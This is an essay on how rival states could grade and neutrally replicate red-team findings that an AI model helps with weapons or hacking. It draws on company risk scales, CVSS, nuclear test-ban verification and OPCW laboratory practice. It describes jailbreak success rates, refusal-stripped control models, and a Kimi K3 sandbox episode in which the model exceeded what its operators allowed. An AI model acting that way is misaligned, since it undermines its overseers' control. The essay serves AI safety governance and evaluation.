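Suppose a second laboratory repeats A's test and again gets ten successes in 200 attempts. B now accepts the transcripts and the rate, but says they don't matter because the model only rephrased a textbook. A replies that they matter a great deal, because most people could not have followed the textbook. Running the test a third time won't help, since both sides agree on what the model wrote but not on how serious it is.

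### What severity is made of

Part of the disagreement is arithmetic. Let N be the number of people who would try the attack in a year, p₀ each one's chance of success without the model, p₁ the chance with it, and H the harm from one success. The extra harm per year is roughly

N × (p₁ − p₀) × H

A's analysts might assume that there are 100 attempts a year, that the model raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, and that each success kills 1,000 people. That gives 100 × 0.002 × 1,000 = 200 extra deaths a year. B's analysts might accept the 0.3 per cent and the 1,000 deaths but assume 20 attempts a year and a 0.25 per cent chance of success without the model. They get 20 × 0.0005 × 1,000 = 10. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be little better than guesses, but A's estimate could be twenty times B's even if they agreed on everything in the transcripts.

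H is probably the easiest to agree on, since both states have experts who know roughly what a given weapon does. The value of p₁ depends on whether the help works and on who receives it. A correct recipe adds little for an expert who already knows it, or for someone who can't do laboratory work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities, describes two ways to estimate this. The first is automated tests that approximate the real danger, for which OpenAI sets in advance the score that suggests a problem. For biological weapons, these tests cover five stages from idea to release, including how to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. The second is slower studies, such as laboratory trials, which check the results of the automated tests. Neither CAISI's DeepSeek report nor Mindgard's work on Kimi established that the help worked.

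The value of p₀ causes the most trouble because it rises over time. When B says the information is freely available, it means available today, and today's sources include other AI models. OpenAI measures help against the tools people had in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the best models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for its most serious weapons threshold. Fixing the date stops B from excusing its model by pointing to another one that gives the same answer. Otherwise, each developer can point to the previous model, and no single model adds much even if together they have made the attack far easier.

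A fixed date has a drawback too. If five other models now give the same help, restricting B's model will save few lives, however dangerous the help is. So the two sides should use 2021 or some other fixed year to decide whether a danger exists, and today's alternatives to decide what restricting one model would achieve. OpenAI similarly allows itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if it says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards everywhere.

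N depends on access and scale, because a model that anyone can download reaches more would-be attackers than one that requires an account the developer can close. How long the extra harm continues depends on whether B can fix the failure. If B closes the gap in its hosted service within a week, A's 200 deaths a year become about four in total. If the weights are public, the harm continues at 200 deaths a year until defences improve or p₀ catches up.

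### The scales in use

Companies and governments have written several scales for dangerous AI, but none was designed to settle a dispute between states. OpenAI and Anthropic apply theirs to their own models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that helps developers of the most advanced models comply with EU law. China has at least three scales. A national standards committee published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025, and an edition from a year later warns of models deceiving their evaluators. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated institute, grades models on its own tests, which are described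 in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI.

| Scale | Levels | What the level depends on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High, Critical | What the model could help someone do, or do alone |
| Anthropic, for weapons | CB-1, CB-2 | Who could make which kind of weapon with its help |
| EU code | None of its own | Each company writes its own tiers |
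| China's Framework 2.0 | Five, from low to extremely serious | Where people use the system, how capable it is, how many use it |
| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI | Green, yellow and red zones | Whether the model has crossed a warning line or a red line |
| CAICT | Controllable, low, medium, high | How the model behaves on CAICT's tests |

OpenAI rates a model High for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. The model is Critical if it can help an expert develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or can complete the whole process itself through connected equipment. For hacking, a model is High if it can automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. It is Critical if it can, without human intervention, produce working attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity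 levels" in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies from a general goal.

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, and weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". CB-2 covers a well-funded team that could use the model in place of one of a few hundred leading specialists to make a new weapon with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic places Claude Opus 5 at CB-1 but not CB-2.

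These levels describe a model's abilities, whereas a red-team finding describes a failure of its safeguards. OpenAI tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, so its grade would be the same whether A's attack worked ten times in 200 or every time. A's success rate matters only at the next step, when someone asks whether the safeguards on a High model are good enough. CAICT does measure behaviour, including how often models produce harmful content under attack, but its tests are less useful for judging what a person could do with the output. To grade A's finding properly, the two states need to know both how dangerous the ability is and how easy it is to get at.

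The EU code won't set a common level either, because signatories must describe and justify their own tiers. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the tiers have to be measurable, based on abilities and fixed in advance, but each company decides how much risk it will accept. Two companies could therefore follow the code and grade the same model differently. Stelling and colleagues scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and all scored below 25 per cent for defining the risk they would tolerate. The thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" and "acceptable", with no measurable condition.

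CAICT's grades are clear but hard to use in a dispute. In July 2025 it graded 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), rating one as controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. Most of its published results do not name the model, so neither a host nor a foreign government can contest a particular grade. CAICT also reported a "200% surge" in harmful outputs from one unnamed Chinese model under attack, which could mean a rise from 1 to 3 per cent or from 30 to 90.

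### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

Testers often can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, and companies differ on whether to act on the higher level or keep the lower one. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for its unreleased model Astra, and it paused internal work on the model that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. In June Anthropic had judged that its Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, though it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If two American companies differ on this, a claimant and a host will too, so they have to agree in advance which level applies when testers are unsure.

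Companies also change their scales while they are using them. Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel weapons on 26 May, about two weeks before it published its verdict on Mythos 5, and said the change would make the threshold fit the danger better. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for halting development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

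In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the model at Critical, which it describes as finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". The original definition requires attacks at all severity levels without any human intervention. A model that needs occasional human help might therefore meet the newer description but not the older one. It is unclear whether OpenAI meant to loosen the level or just to describe it in plainer words.

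Both companies may have had good reasons, but a rival state would call any such change self-serving. A finding should therefore be rated on the version of the scale in force when A committed to its test plan.

### One finding under three scales

Suppose A and B accept the ten outputs, and their chemists agree that the outputs would help a science graduate with no special training make a known chemical agent, and that one successful use could kill several dozen people. They also agree that nothing available in 2021 would have helped as much, that two other open-weight models now do, and that B's model runs in a consumer app with 300 million users.

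| Scale | Probable grade | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | A novice gets help with a known threat that 2021 tools did not give |
| Anthropic | Below CB-1 | Several dozen deaths are not a catastrophe in Anthropic's sense |
| China's Framework 2.0 | One of the upper levels | 300 million people use the system |

OpenAI's grade is the least certain. The finding fits the wording of the High level, but OpenAI says its framework is about severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI also uses its biological tests as the indicator for chemical weapons, so its tests might miss this finding. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the worst harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems.

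If B withdraws the model from the app and licenses it to one company with 50 staff, the Chinese grade should fall and the American ones should stay the same. If the agent causes a contagious disease, all three scales will probably put the finding near the top. Disputes are therefore most likely over failures that could kill dozens or hundreds of people, and A could pick whichever scale gives the most serious grade.

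The gaps are wider for hacking. Kimi K3 broke through a simulated company network without defenders in one of ten attempts. That falls short of an attack on "reasonably hardened targets", but OpenAI might still rate it High for exploiting flaws that matter in practice. Anthropic tests its models for hacking skill and filters hacking requests, but the four thresholds in its policy cover known weapons, novel weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, not hacking. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with EU and Californian rules in mind, defines cyber risk more broadly, to include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers, which Kimi K3 arguably does.

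### Which dangers both sides recognise

Both sides accept help with weapons, autonomous cyberattack and loss of human control as broad categories of serious failure. OpenAI and the Shanghai framework cover all three in some form, and Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, lists them among the four systemic risks in the EU code. China's Framework 2.0 warns that people could learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI, and includes a principle on preventing loss of control.

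The fourth risk in the EU code is manipulation, and the disagreement over it isn't between China and the West. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it did not fit the company's criteria for severe harm. The same year, Shanghai AI Lab tested recent models for persuasion and put most of them in its yellow zone, where developers should strengthen safeguards and control deployment. It found none had crossed the yellow line for hacking, but that result is out of date because models have since become much better at hacking. Developers still disagree over whether persuasion belongs on the scale.

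The phrase "loss of control" is more widely shared than any one definition of it. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, cites the researcher Zilan Qian on how many definitions Chinese writers use. What happened in the Kimi K3 sandbox counts as loss of control if the term means that a system did something its operators had not allowed for, but not if it means that people can no longer stop the system.

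The two sides disagree completely about political content. In its evaluation of DeepSeek, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated what CAISI called inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI services to uphold core socialist values. Under a technical standard published in 2024, a service should refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it ought to refuse. The same answer about Taiwan could fail the American test and pass the Chinese one. No common scale can grade political content, and including it would give each state a reason to reject the rest of the scale.

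According to the Center for American Progress, Chinese state television proposed in August 2026 that talks start by separating "a genuine security threat" from mere technological competition. The think tank built on this by suggesting a deliberately narrow definition to start with. A narrow definition seems right for red-team findings too, but the phrase "a genuine security threat" does little by itself to settle disputes, since each government is likely to see its own complaints as security and the other's as competition. The US–China incident channel also has no defined level at which either side must raise an alert.

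### What a shared formula settles

Computer security has had a common severity score for two decades. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a software flaw a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High and scores from 9.0 up are Critical. In version 3.1, still widely used, a rater answers eight questions, such as whether an attacker can work over the internet and whether a user has to click on something. Each answer has a fixed value. For most flaws,

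score = impact + 8.22 × access × complexity × privileges × user action

capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal. A flaw that gives any stranger on the internet full control, with no login and no click, has an impact of 5.87. The rest comes to 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, so the score is 9.8. The value 0.77 stands for low complexity. If the rater judges the complexity to be high, the value falls to 0.44 and the score to 8.1, from Critical to High.

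That judgement would be hard to make for A's attack. Complexity is low if the attacker can expect repeatable success, and high if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. An attack that works once in 20 attempts, and almost always at least once in 90 if the odds are the same each time, fits both descriptions, so A would choose low and B would choose high.

Trained raters with nothing at stake also disagree. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues had 196 CVSS users rate common types of flaw and found that they answered several of the questions inconsistently. When 59 of them later rated the same flaws again, 68 per cent changed their severity ratings. *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), by Jonathan Spring and colleagues at CERT/CC's parent institute, cites a survey in which more than half of the respondents were not consistently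 within four points of the right score, a margin wider than the High and Critical bands together. Spring and colleagues also complained that nobody had properly justified the numbers in the formula.

CVSS is still useful, because every score comes with a short string that records the eight answers. Two raters who reach 9.8 and 8.1 can see from their strings that they differ only on complexity. A similar record would help A and B more than the score itself. If each had to publish its values for harm, baseline, skill, access and repair, their experts could work on the one or two values that differ.

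The CVSS formula can't be used unchanged for AI failures. It measures impact as loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the attacked system. A chatbot that gives working instructions for making a weapon causes none of these losses, so on a plain reading the flaw scores 0. Version 4.0, published in 2023, lets raters note a danger to human safety, but the note doesn't change the score.

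### A limit of 150 kilotons

The United States and the Soviet Union spent years arguing about whether one of them had broken an exact limit they had both agreed to. In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb, from the end of March 1976. The United States did not ratify the treaty for 16 years, but both governments said they would respect the limit.

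The negotiators expected trouble with measurement. They agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. A protocol also required each side to hand over geological data on its test sites and the yields of two tests from each distinct area, so that the other could calibrate its instruments. But this exchange was due only on ratification, so the United States didn't get the data. Later administrations then refused to ratify, partly because they couldn't measure Soviet tests well enough.

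American analysts had to estimate Soviet yields from seismic waves that they recorded thousands of kilometres away. The usual relation is

m = a + b × log₁₀ Y

where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b are constants that seismologists fit to explosions of known yield. The Americans had known yields mainly from Nevada, where the rock deep underground is hot and absorbs much of the wave's energy. Under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, it is old and cold and carries the wave well. The same bomb therefore registers about 0.4 of a magnitude higher there.

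Take a Soviet test of magnitude 6.1. Later work put a at 4.45 and b at 0.75 for the Soviet site, which gives

Y = 10^((6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75) = 10^2.2 ≈ 158 kilotons

This estimate is slightly over the limit, but the excess is well within the method's error. If a is 4.05, which is roughly right for Nevada, the same reading gives about 540 kilotons, more than three times the limit. An error of 0.1 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by about 36 per cent.

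American officials knew about the difference and corrected for it, but for years they disagreed about how much to correct. In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Moscow denied it. The same year the seismologists Lynn Sykes and Inés Cifuentes recalibrated the formula for the Soviet site using waves that travel along the earth's surface, which the hot rock affects less. They found that the seven largest Soviet tests had nearly identical yields, close to 150 kilotons, as one would expect if the Soviet Union was testing up to the limit. In 1986 the New York Times reported that the CIA had changed its method, lowering its estimates by about 20 per cent. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

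The two governments then measured explosions together in the Joint Verification Experiment. On 17 August 1988 a Soviet team took measurements at an American test in Nevada, and on 14 September an American team did the same at a Soviet test near Semipalatinsk. Both bombs were to yield between 100 and 150 kilotons. The Americans favoured CORRTEX, a method in which they lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb and worked out the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. The Soviet side preferred seismology, which did not require foreigners at its test site. Both methods recorded the explosions, so American seismologists now had a Soviet test whose yield their own colleagues had measured at the site.

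In June 1990 the two states signed a new protocol that allowed on-site measurement of tests above 50 kilotons. The US Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to none that September, and it came into force in December. Better relations under Mikhail Gorbachev helped, and the Reagan administration probably had other reasons for delay besides measurement. But the limit had stayed at 150 kilotons throughout, and the negotiators needed a way of measuring yields that both sides had checked on the same explosions.

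### Calibrating a severity scale

An attack success rate is easy to read from a distance, but the harm it implies depends on local conditions, much as the explosive yield implied by a seismic magnitude does. Japan's institute got more than twice the success rate in Japanese as in English when it tested the same model. A rate of 5 per cent on state A's test might correspond to 2 per cent on state B's and 12 per cent on a third country's, so a limit of "no more than 3 per cent" would restart the dispute.

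A and B could calibrate their tests as the two governments calibrated their seismic measurements. Each would offer one open-weight model, and both would run their own tests on both models. Experts from both sides would then read the same few hundred outputs without knowing which model wrote them or what the other side's experts had decided. Comparing the experts' judgments with the test scores would give each test its own constants for converting scores into a level of seriousness. A and B should do this before any accusation, because afterwards each side will know which constants favour it.

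The analogy fails in one respect, because "meaningful assistance" has no true value independent of measurement, as a bomb's yield does. The nearest equivalent is a trial in which volunteers with basic training attempt harmless stand-in tasks, half of them with the model and half without. It measures p₁ − p₀ directly, at least for those tasks. Such trials are too slow and expensive to run for every finding, but one or two that both states observe could serve the purpose of the two explosions in 1988 and show how accurate the cheaper tests are. Both states will probably have released newer models before a trial ends, so the trial would have to calibrate the tests and the graders, and the parties would need to check that calibration again with each generation of models.

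## Having a neutral laboratory repeat the test

Neither state is likely to accept a repeat that the other one ran. A will say that B's experts didn't try if they can't make its attack work, and B will dismiss a success by A's allies as biased. Neutral replication, a repeat by a laboratory that answers to neither state, avoids both complaints. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning those weapons, already uses roughly this process to check findings that hostile governments dispute. Most of its methods would also work for AI models.

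### The protocol

By this stage A has lodged its sealed record and B has kept a frozen copy of the version A tested. A small secretariat that runs no tests itself can then manage the repeat:

1. Both states sign the terms. These state A's claim in one sentence (this version, these 20 requests, about 5 per cent), what counts as a success, how many attempts each laboratory makes and how many successes confirm the finding.
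2. A unseals the part of its record that contains the attack. B hands over the frozen model, and the secretariat checks it against the hash B published on release day.
3. The secretariat chooses two laboratories and prepares the controls. It writes down which sample is which and publishes a timestamped hash of that list.
4. Each laboratory sets up the model and checks some of A's logged outputs against it. Observers from both states inspect the settings, then either sign them or object on the spot.
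5. The laboratories run the test separately, without contact, using fresh random seeds.
6. The secretariat removes anything from the outputs that identifies the model or the attack, shuffles them and sends them to graders from neither state.
7. The secretariat opens the list of controls in front of both states, counts the successes and applies the rule.

The signature in step 4 matters because a host that has signed the settings will struggle to call the test faulty later. When three friendly institutes tested Llama 3.1 on school maths in 2024, they found the mistakes in their set-ups only after comparing scores. Rivals have to look for mistakes before anyone knows the score, because afterwards only the loser will want to find any.

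Each laboratory makes 200 attempts in each of three groups:

| Group | What the laboratory runs | What it should get |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed attack | A's attack on B's frozen model | Unknown |
| Control that should fail | The same requests with an old public jailbreak that B's model resists | Hardly any successes |
| Control that should succeed | The same requests on a model known to be vulnerable | Many successes |

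If the control that should fail produces many successes, the graders are probably flagging harmless text. If the control that should succeed produces few, the laboratory is missing successes, perhaps because its software cuts answers short. Either result voids the run, whichever state it would have favoured.

The ideal vulnerable model for the control is an earlier version of B's model, from before B repaired the weakness. A may have built its attack for B's model alone, so the attack might fail on a different weak model, making the control uninformative. If no earlier version is available, the laboratory can use a copy of B's model with its refusals removed. Such a copy complies however the request is worded, so it checks the counting but not whether the laboratory delivered the attack properly. The rerun of A's logged outputs in step 4 partly fills that gap.

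Graders who know which outputs came from the disputed model may be unintentionally biased. Shuffling the outputs helps, but a grader may still recognise a model by its style. At the end, the secretariat should ask the graders to guess which group each output came from. If they do much better than chance, the blinding failed, and both states should know that before they read the result. Each output needs at least two experts, so at ten minutes an output, grading 600 outputs takes at least 200 hours of expert time. Governments can do this for a serious accusation but not for every finding.

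The observers see settings, logs and counts, and file any objection in writing the same day. They don't touch the machines or read the harmful outputs. B will unavoidably learn A's attack and can then repair the weakness, but A's observers don't need to see B's weights.

### Six successes in 200

Suppose the agreed rule is that a laboratory confirms the finding if at least six of its 200 attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of a confirmation is

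1 − Σ C(200, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(200 − k), summed over k = 0 to 5

which gives these figures:

| True rate | Chance of six or more successes |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 1.6% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 3% | 56% |
| 5% | 94% |

The rule therefore misses a true success rate of 5 per cent about 6 per cent of the time. The 0.5 per cent row represents a background rate, the share of attempts that would count as successes even if the attack did nothing. This happens because the model sometimes answers a plain request or a grader makes a mistake. At that rate, the rule wrongly confirms the attack less than once in 1,000 runs. The threshold of five for ordinary repeats would do so about six times as often. B could lose its foreign customers if a neutral laboratory confirms the finding, so the stricter threshold seems fair.

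Under this rule, a weaker attack with a true success rate of 3 per cent has only about an even chance of being confirmed, so a result of "not confirmed" does not show that the model is safe. The parties also have to fix the number of runs. If A's attack works 2 per cent of the time and A could keep asking for new runs, it would get its confirmation after about five on average.

The table also shows how much the result depends on the graders. If they wrongly flag 2 per cent of harmless outputs, a harmless model has a 21 per cent chance of being "confirmed" as dangerous. The control that should fail catches some of these false confirmations. If more than three successes from that control void a run, about one honest run in 50 would be void. Graders with a 2 per cent error rate would still pass this check 43 per cent of the time, so the harmless model would be confirmed as dangerous in about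 9 per cent of runs.

A second laboratory with its own graders reduces that to under 1 per cent. If the two laboratories shared graders, they would share the graders' mistakes, and the second run would add much less.

If the true rate is 5 per cent, two honest laboratories will disagree about 12 per cent of the time. A third laboratory should then run the same test and the majority should decide. That lowers the chance of missing a 5 per cent rate from 6 per cent to about 1 per cent, and the chance of wrongly confirming a 0.5 per cent background to about one in a million. These figures account for random error, but not for a mistake that all the laboratories inherit, such as a bad translation of A's requests.

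### How the OPCW qualifies its laboratories

The OPCW does not require its laboratories to be independent of national governments. Its *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 states, many of which belong to armed forces or defence ministries. China, Russia and the United States have two each, and Iran has one. To qualify, a laboratory needs outside accreditation for its quality controls and at least two As and a B in its last three OPCW proficiency tests. Four of the 29 were suspended in March 2026, so the OPCW will not send them real samples.

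In a proficiency test, the organisers add chemicals to samples and the laboratories have to identify them. Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory that takes part, has 15 days to analyse six samples, according to Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*. Slides by Atas show that each participant also receives blanks and controls.

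OPCW (2026) published the results of the latest test in March. A South Korean laboratory prepared the samples, which contained seven chemicals to identify, and a Spanish one helped to evaluate the answers. Of the 25 laboratories that took the test for a grade, 12 identified all seven chemicals with adequate data, including both Chinese laboratories, both Russian ones, Iran's, Britain's Porton Down and Livermore in the United States. So laboratories of governments that accuse each other of lying about chemical weapons give the same answers when nobody knows in advance which answer would suit which government.

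Hungary's laboratory named all seven chemicals correctly but got a D because it did not supply enough data to support any of the identifications. By the same standard, a laboratory that reports that an attack on an AI model works should score nothing if it leaves out the logs, settings and grades, even if the attack does work. Any laboratory that makes an error must also explain it in writing and say what it has changed before it can enter the next test.

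An AI version would need models with known flaws. The organisers could take an open-weight model, train a weakness into it and measure how often a given attack succeeds over many thousands of attempts. Laboratories would then get the model, the attack and a deadline. If the true success rate were 5 per cent, a competent laboratory making 200 attempts would report between 4 and 17 successes about 98 times in 100. The organisers should include some models with no planted flaw, to identify laboratories that report a flaw in every model.

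### Salisbury, 2018

On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. British scientists at Porton Down identified it as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Britain asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to check the identification.

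According to the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), its team worked in Britain from 21 to 23 March. The team checked the three patients' identities against official photographs, took their blood, and collected its own samples from places that might still be contaminated. It tracked who handled each sample at every stage. It also asked for "splits", portions of the samples that the British had already taken, to verify the British analysis.

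Wilson (2018), Britain's representative, added in *OPCW Executive Council meeting* that the team had used only its own equipment. Two laboratories analysed the environmental samples, two others analysed the blood, and all four found the agent. On 12 April the OPCW confirmed the British identification. It left the chemical's name out of its public summary but included it in the full report, which it sent to every member state at Britain's request.

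Two days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Moscow had obtained confidential results from the Spiez Laboratory in Switzerland, which had analysed samples for the OPCW. PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent* reports that he said the samples contained a different agent, BZ, and its precursor, a chemical used to make it. He added that NATO countries had held BZ in their arsenals and that Russia had never developed it. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, reports that he cited a laboratory report dated 27 March. DW, the German broadcaster, gives a fuller account, in which Lavrov said the laboratory had also found A-234, a Novichok and so the kind of agent Britain had named, but called its presence strange because the substance evaporates so easily.

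Spiez's spokesman said in TASS's *Swiss Spiez Laboratory ‘bound to OPCW for confidentiality’, says spokesperson* that its contract with the OPCW prevented any comment, so the laboratory could not defend itself. Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018) also quotes him as saying that the OPCW had refused a Russian request to name the laboratories involved.

The OPCW answered on 18 April in its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018). Ahmet Üzümcü said that the precursor, known as 3Q, was in a control sample prepared by the OPCW's own laboratory and had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury. Two laboratories had reported it, as they should have, and the OPCW's report recorded this. They had found no other chemical. Even TASS, the Russian state news agency, carried the explanation.

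The explanation is convincing because it accounts for how a competent laboratory could have recorded a chemical related to BZ. But outsiders had to trust the OPCW. Üzümcü told the council that the OPCW doesn't give full laboratory reports even to member states, since these could reveal which laboratories did the work. If the OPCW had published a timestamped hash of the list of controls before sending out the samples, it could have shown within hours that 3Q had been on the list from the start. Step 3 of the AI protocol exists for this reason, since any test with a control that should succeed will produce some alarming outputs unrelated to B's model, and somebody may leak them.

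The replication settled which chemical poisoned the three people. Later that year, OPCW (2018) reported that the same agent had poisoned Charles Rowley and Dawn Sturgess. Replication did not settle who had made or used the agent. Wilson told the council that neither the British analysis nor the OPCW's identified the country or laboratory of origin. The agent's high purity suggested a sophisticated laboratory. To attribute the attack, Britain also relied on intelligence, Russia's record of assassinations and motive.

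The result did not persuade Russia either. According to Wilson, the Russian embassy in London had tweeted before the result came out that Moscow would accept the findings only if Russian experts took part. Some governments were still raising the case six years later. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General on Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2024), the Director-General replied that he had nothing to add on Salisbury.

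A dispute about an AI model is easier in one respect, because B does not deny having built the model. If the two laboratories confirm A's finding, they establish that the frozen copy gives these outputs and roughly how often, and the controls rule out the test itself as the cause. How dangerous the outputs are must still be judged on the severity scale.

Observers from both states would also remove the Russian embassy's excuse, though it might find another. But the OPCW protects its laboratories by keeping their names secret, and observers would make it impossible to hide those names from the two governments. The risk is real. In October 2018 the Dutch government announced that it had caught four Russian intelligence officers that April trying to hack the OPCW's network, and said that they had planned to travel on to Spiez.

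### Open and closed models

If the model is open-weight, B cannot veto the test, and any country with the hardware and skill can run it. The laboratory can also easily make the vulnerable control by removing the refusals from its own copy. The result covers only the weights, not the filters on B's own service.

Several countries may test the same model at once and publish different numbers, or publish only the results they like best. The protocol still helps if every laboratory registers its run with the secretariat before starting and reports the result, whatever it is. For the largest models, such as Kimi K3, hardware is still the main limit on repeating the test.

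With a closed model, the laboratory needs B's consent, and each way of getting access has a weakness:

| Route | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| B sends encrypted weights to secure hardware at the laboratory | B cannot interfere with the run | The weights may be worth billions, so the laboratory becomes a target for thieves |
| Laboratory staff run the test at B's data centre | The weights never leave B | B controls the building and the machines |
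| The laboratory uses B's public service as an ordinary customer | B need not agree | B can change the model or close the account, and its logs will contain the attack |

Sending the laboratory the weights would give the strongest evidence, but few companies would agree to it. A closed developer would probably accept at most a test at B's data centre, where the laboratory's own logging software and attested hardware would limit what B could change. Testing the public service is a useful fallback, although it would cover the current model and filters instead of the frozen copy.

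If B refuses every route that needs its consent, nobody can run a neutral test of the frozen model. In practice this favours the United States, because its leading developers mostly keep their models closed.

### Who could run the test

No existing body could take on this job tomorrow.

| Candidate | Independence | Computing power | Skill | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Good politically, weaker financially | Depends on American chips | Strong, especially across languages | No public record with weapons material |
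| The international network, NAAIMES | Poor in a US–China dispute | Strong, through its members | Strongest | Probably good in a few members, uneven across ten |
| China's network, CnAISDA | Poor in a US–China dispute | Probably enough for Chinese models | Strong on automated tests | Unacceptable to Washington |
| A UN body | Best on paper | None yet | None yet | None yet |

Singapore comes closest to having a neutral laboratory. Its institute, founded in 2024, tests models for data leaks, cybersecurity threats, fraud and harmful content, and checks whether safeguards hold in languages other than English, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. It has already repeated tests alongside the American and British institutes. The government also wants the role. In The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards,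 incident reporting* (2026), the minister Tan Kiat How called for common ground on evaluation and compared Singapore's possible role in AI to its role in finance, as a place where companies and investors from different countries can work with confidence. An opinion piece in The Business Times, *Pacing AI development is possible. How can Singapore contribute to this?*, proposes the city as a convenor and testbed for verifiable AI agreements. Singapore also has a defence laboratory on the OPCW's list, DSO National Laboratories, which identified all seven chemicals in the latest test and would know how to handle dangerous samples and keep secrets.

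A Singaporean laboratory would have a financial conflict of interest in some disputes. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (The Straits Times) reports that Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a US$30 billion investment round in Anthropic in February 2026. If a Chinese claimant accused one of Anthropic's models, the laboratory's government would be a major shareholder in the accused company. Singapore's digital policy ministry also signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October, and *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) describes an earlier one with Microsoft. These agreements give Singapore access and experience, but Beijing could fairly cite them as reasons to doubt its neutrality.

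Getting chips may be a bigger problem. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that in mid-November the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, on the news aggregator HeadTopics, lists Singapore among five countries that now need licences for such chips, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. If that list is right, a Singaporean laboratory would either need Washington's permission to buy its machines or have to rent them from an American company. Buying enough hardware before any dispute starts would solve most of this problem.

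The international network has the most skill. It took its present name in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator, according to the British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In a February announcement, NIST said that the American centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Government agencies normally do this, but it is awkward for a referee. The British institute, probably the most experienced tester outside the United States, had already co-written the assessment of Kimi K3 with CAISI.

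The network has also not written rules for this kind of test. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), its first best-practice document, leaves out red-teaming, tests of safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task. It does recommend that evaluators record every change they make to a test and the effect of each change, a rule that a neutral laboratory could adopt unchanged.

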